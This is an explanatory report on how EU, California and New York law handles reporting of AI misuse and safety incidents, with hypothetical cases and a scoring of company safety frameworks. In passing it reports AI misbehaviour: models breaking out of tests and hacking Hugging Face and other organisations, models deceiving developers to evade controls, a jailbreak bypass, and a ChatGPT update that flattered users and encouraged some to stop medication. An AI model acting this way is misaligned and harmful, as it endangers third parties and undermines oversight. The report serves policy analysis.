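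The law firm Latham & Watkins observed that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. Cyberattacks, for example, have their own reporting deadline in the code but do not appear in the Act's definition of a serious incident, which prevails if the two conflict. If spies used a model to steal a company's designs without damaging anything, the model's developer could argue that it did not have to report the theft. The AI Office could answer that the theft seriously harmed the company's property.

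### The Commission's powers since August 2026

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

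*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union law that banned "nudification" apps, also made the AI Office the sole enforcer of the AI Act for most products that companies build on their own models, and for AI built into the largest online platforms. ChatGPT appears to fall into the first group, and Grok on X into the second. According to Digital Policy Alert, these powers have also applied since 2 August.

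For these products, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can order the company to explain its system and keep relevant documents, and can make the company's promises legally binding. A company may have to pay a penalty for each day it refuses an inspection. These powers could matter a great deal for misuse, because the public record of it comes mostly from the developers. An inspector could look at the cases a developer chose not to publish and check when its staff first knew about them.

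### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's figure. These developers must publish a report on each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

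SB 53 requires a developer to publish its own safety framework and follow it, but does not require the developer to find the remaining risk acceptable before release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a company's own framework. A company with a vague framework runs less legal risk than one with a strict framework, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

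Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

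The second item matters most for misuse, but its threshold is very high. Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

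The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Individual reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office must produce an anonymised summary each year.

Employees could reveal incidents that a company fails to report, and SB 53 bans retaliation against some who do. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of protected employees and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought.

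### New York's shorter deadline

California's SB 53 inspired frameworks in two other states, New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. Under that agreement, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report any incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports.

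The 72-hour limit is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, but it starts only when the developer decides that an incident has happened. A company could investigate for a month before deciding and still meet the deadline. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Three invented incidents

Suppose a researcher shows a developer a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers about biological weapons, and the developer finds no sign that anyone has used it for harm. A second developer bans a fraud ring that was using its model to write to victims, before any victim has paid. A third learns that criminals used its model to attack a regional electricity company. The attack destroyed control equipment and caused $300 million of damage, but nobody was hurt.

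| Event | EU | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak with no known harm | No incident report, but perhaps an updated risk report | Discretionary | Probably discretionary |
| Blocked fraud ring | Discretionary | Discretionary | Probably discretionary |
| Damaging cyberattack | Report within 2 days | Discretionary | Probably discretionary |

In the EU, the jailbreak is not a serious incident because it has led to no harm. It may be a near miss, and if it undermines the developer's case that the risk is acceptable, the developer should send the AI Office an updated report. A developer that repaired the weakness the same day could argue that its case still held. In California, the developer does not have to tell the state. Based on any public account of what the Fable 5 bypass did, SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report it, even though it led to the US government's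 order in June.

No jurisdiction requires the company to report the fraud ring, because nobody lost money. If victims had lost money, the EU developer would need to decide whether they had suffered "serious harm to property", for which the code gives no minimum sum. A pensioner who loses $50,000 has surely suffered serious harm. It is less clear whether a thousand people who lose $50 each, for the same total, count as one serious incident or a thousand minor ones.

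The cyberattack shows the widest gap between the laws. If it took place on 1 March and the developer learned of its model's role on 20 March, the developer's first report to the EU would be due by 22 March. If engineers had quickly restored the equipment from backups, the disruption would not be irreversible, but the five-day limit for cyberattacks would probably still apply. The damage is less than a third of California's $1 billion threshold. Even a $2 billion attack might not qualify if people directed it, because California's definition requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. People approved the main steps of the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, and an attack with similar supervision could fall outside the definition even if it did enormous damage.

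California's threshold also excludes the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people died. An EU developer would have ten days to report a death that its model had indirectly led to. The developer would first have to decide whether conversations about violence had contributed to the killings or had only revealed the person's state of mind.

### How much companies promise to look for

Both the EU code and SB 53 rely on safety frameworks that the companies write themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which researchers at SaferAI based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score achieved on each criterion would get 54%.

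| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to find unknown risks. Their frameworks focus on set categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and don't describe how the company would notice other kinds of threat. This matters after release because users invent kinds of misuse that developers have not thought of, as OpenAI found with GPT-3.

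It is also hard to hold companies to their frameworks. Under many of them, a company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Some had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

The scores measure what companies promise in writing, not what they do. When Anthropic received the highest score, its biological classifiers had already been off on its contractors' platforms for about seven months. A company may also do more than it promises, especially if it fears that a regulator will hold it to everything it writes. The scores depend partly on the researchers' judgement, and they reflect whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. Low scores are also unsurprising, because a young industry is being compared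 against standards that aviation took decades to develop. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which company is safest, but good evidence that regulators would have little to enforce if they relied on these documents alone.

### Reports that companies don't control

Under all these laws, the developer is usually the first to decide whether an event is serious enough to report. California's Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports from the public, and the EU code requires signatories to tell users and other third parties about any channel for reporting serious incidents directly to the authorities. But these channels are meant for the same serious incidents, so they would not reveal a pattern of smaller harms.

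Public incident databases collect a wider range of cases. The AI Incident Database publishes cases that people submit, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects AI news from around the world. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that these databases typically hold separate news events, which can involve any AI system. Counting the entries shows roughly how often each kind of event makes the news, but reveals little about how any one system behaves. Relying on the press means that a journalist has usually checked the story, but the databases miss events that no journalist covered.

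Dai and colleagues propose that an administrator collect reports from people affected by a single system, look for patterns over time, and decide in advance which patterns should lead to action. They base this on the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. One report of heart inflammation proves little, but officials investigate if such reports become more common than the normal rate would predict. As far as Dai and colleagues know, no scheme that meets their full definition is in mainstream use for AI.

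Informal reports can already lead developers to fix problems. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage some of them to stop taking their medication. People complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But problems spread more easily on social media if they are funny or shocking and easy for many people to reproduce. A fault that affects only a small group is much less likely to spread.

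The administrator of a reporting system can be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a government or charity. An outside body best protects the reports from a company's influence, but it has more difficulty verifying them. People can invent a conversation with a chatbot, and a rival could organise hundreds of false complaints. The developer could check a transcript against its own records, but the outside body would then depend on the company again. A regulator with the power to demand those records could avoid this problem.

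Misuse creates another difficulty because the user is the offender and will not report it. Victims have to report it instead, which they can do only if they know that AI was involved. Women whose photographs Grok altered could see both the picture and the account that had posted it. Victims of romance scams rarely know whether a model wrote the messages, or which one. If someone gets AI help with a biological weapon, there may be no victim to report it until the weapon is used.

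Under-reporting would matter less if the share of victims who report stayed constant. Suppose 1,000 people a month lose money to frauds that use a certain chatbot, and 2% of them report it, producing 20 reports. The developer then improves its safeguards, and the number of victims falls to 500. If 2% still report, the number of reports falls to 10, which reflects the improvement. But if a television programme about the frauds raises the share to 4%, the number of reports stays at 20 and the safeguards appear to have had no effect. A survey of a random sample of people would help separate changes in the number of victims from changes in reporting, because it would also reach victims who never report.

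### What regulators had done by December 2026

The first real tests of these laws were incidents in which no malicious user was directing the models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked the hosting site Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during security tests. The reporting rules for such incidents overlap with those for misuse.

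OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the AI agent hacks before they told the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). A Commission official said it would decide later whether to follow up "more formally". KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission has since sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November. The Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, whether they affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. At that point, the Commission had not fined either company.

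The companies may argue that the AI Act exempts research on models before they go on the market. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official told reporters the Act applies once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. That reading could be challenged in court. The exemption doesn't apply to ordinary misuse, because the criminals are using a product that is already on sale.

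California, by contrast, said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the hack is not known to have caused either.

OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That change would address what happened to Hugging Face, but it would not require developers to report a criminal who used a released model to do the same thing.

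The public doesn't yet know how many critical safety incidents developers have reported to California, because the reports are confidential and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Because the reporting threshold is high, a summary listing no incidents would be weak evidence that little misuse had occurred.
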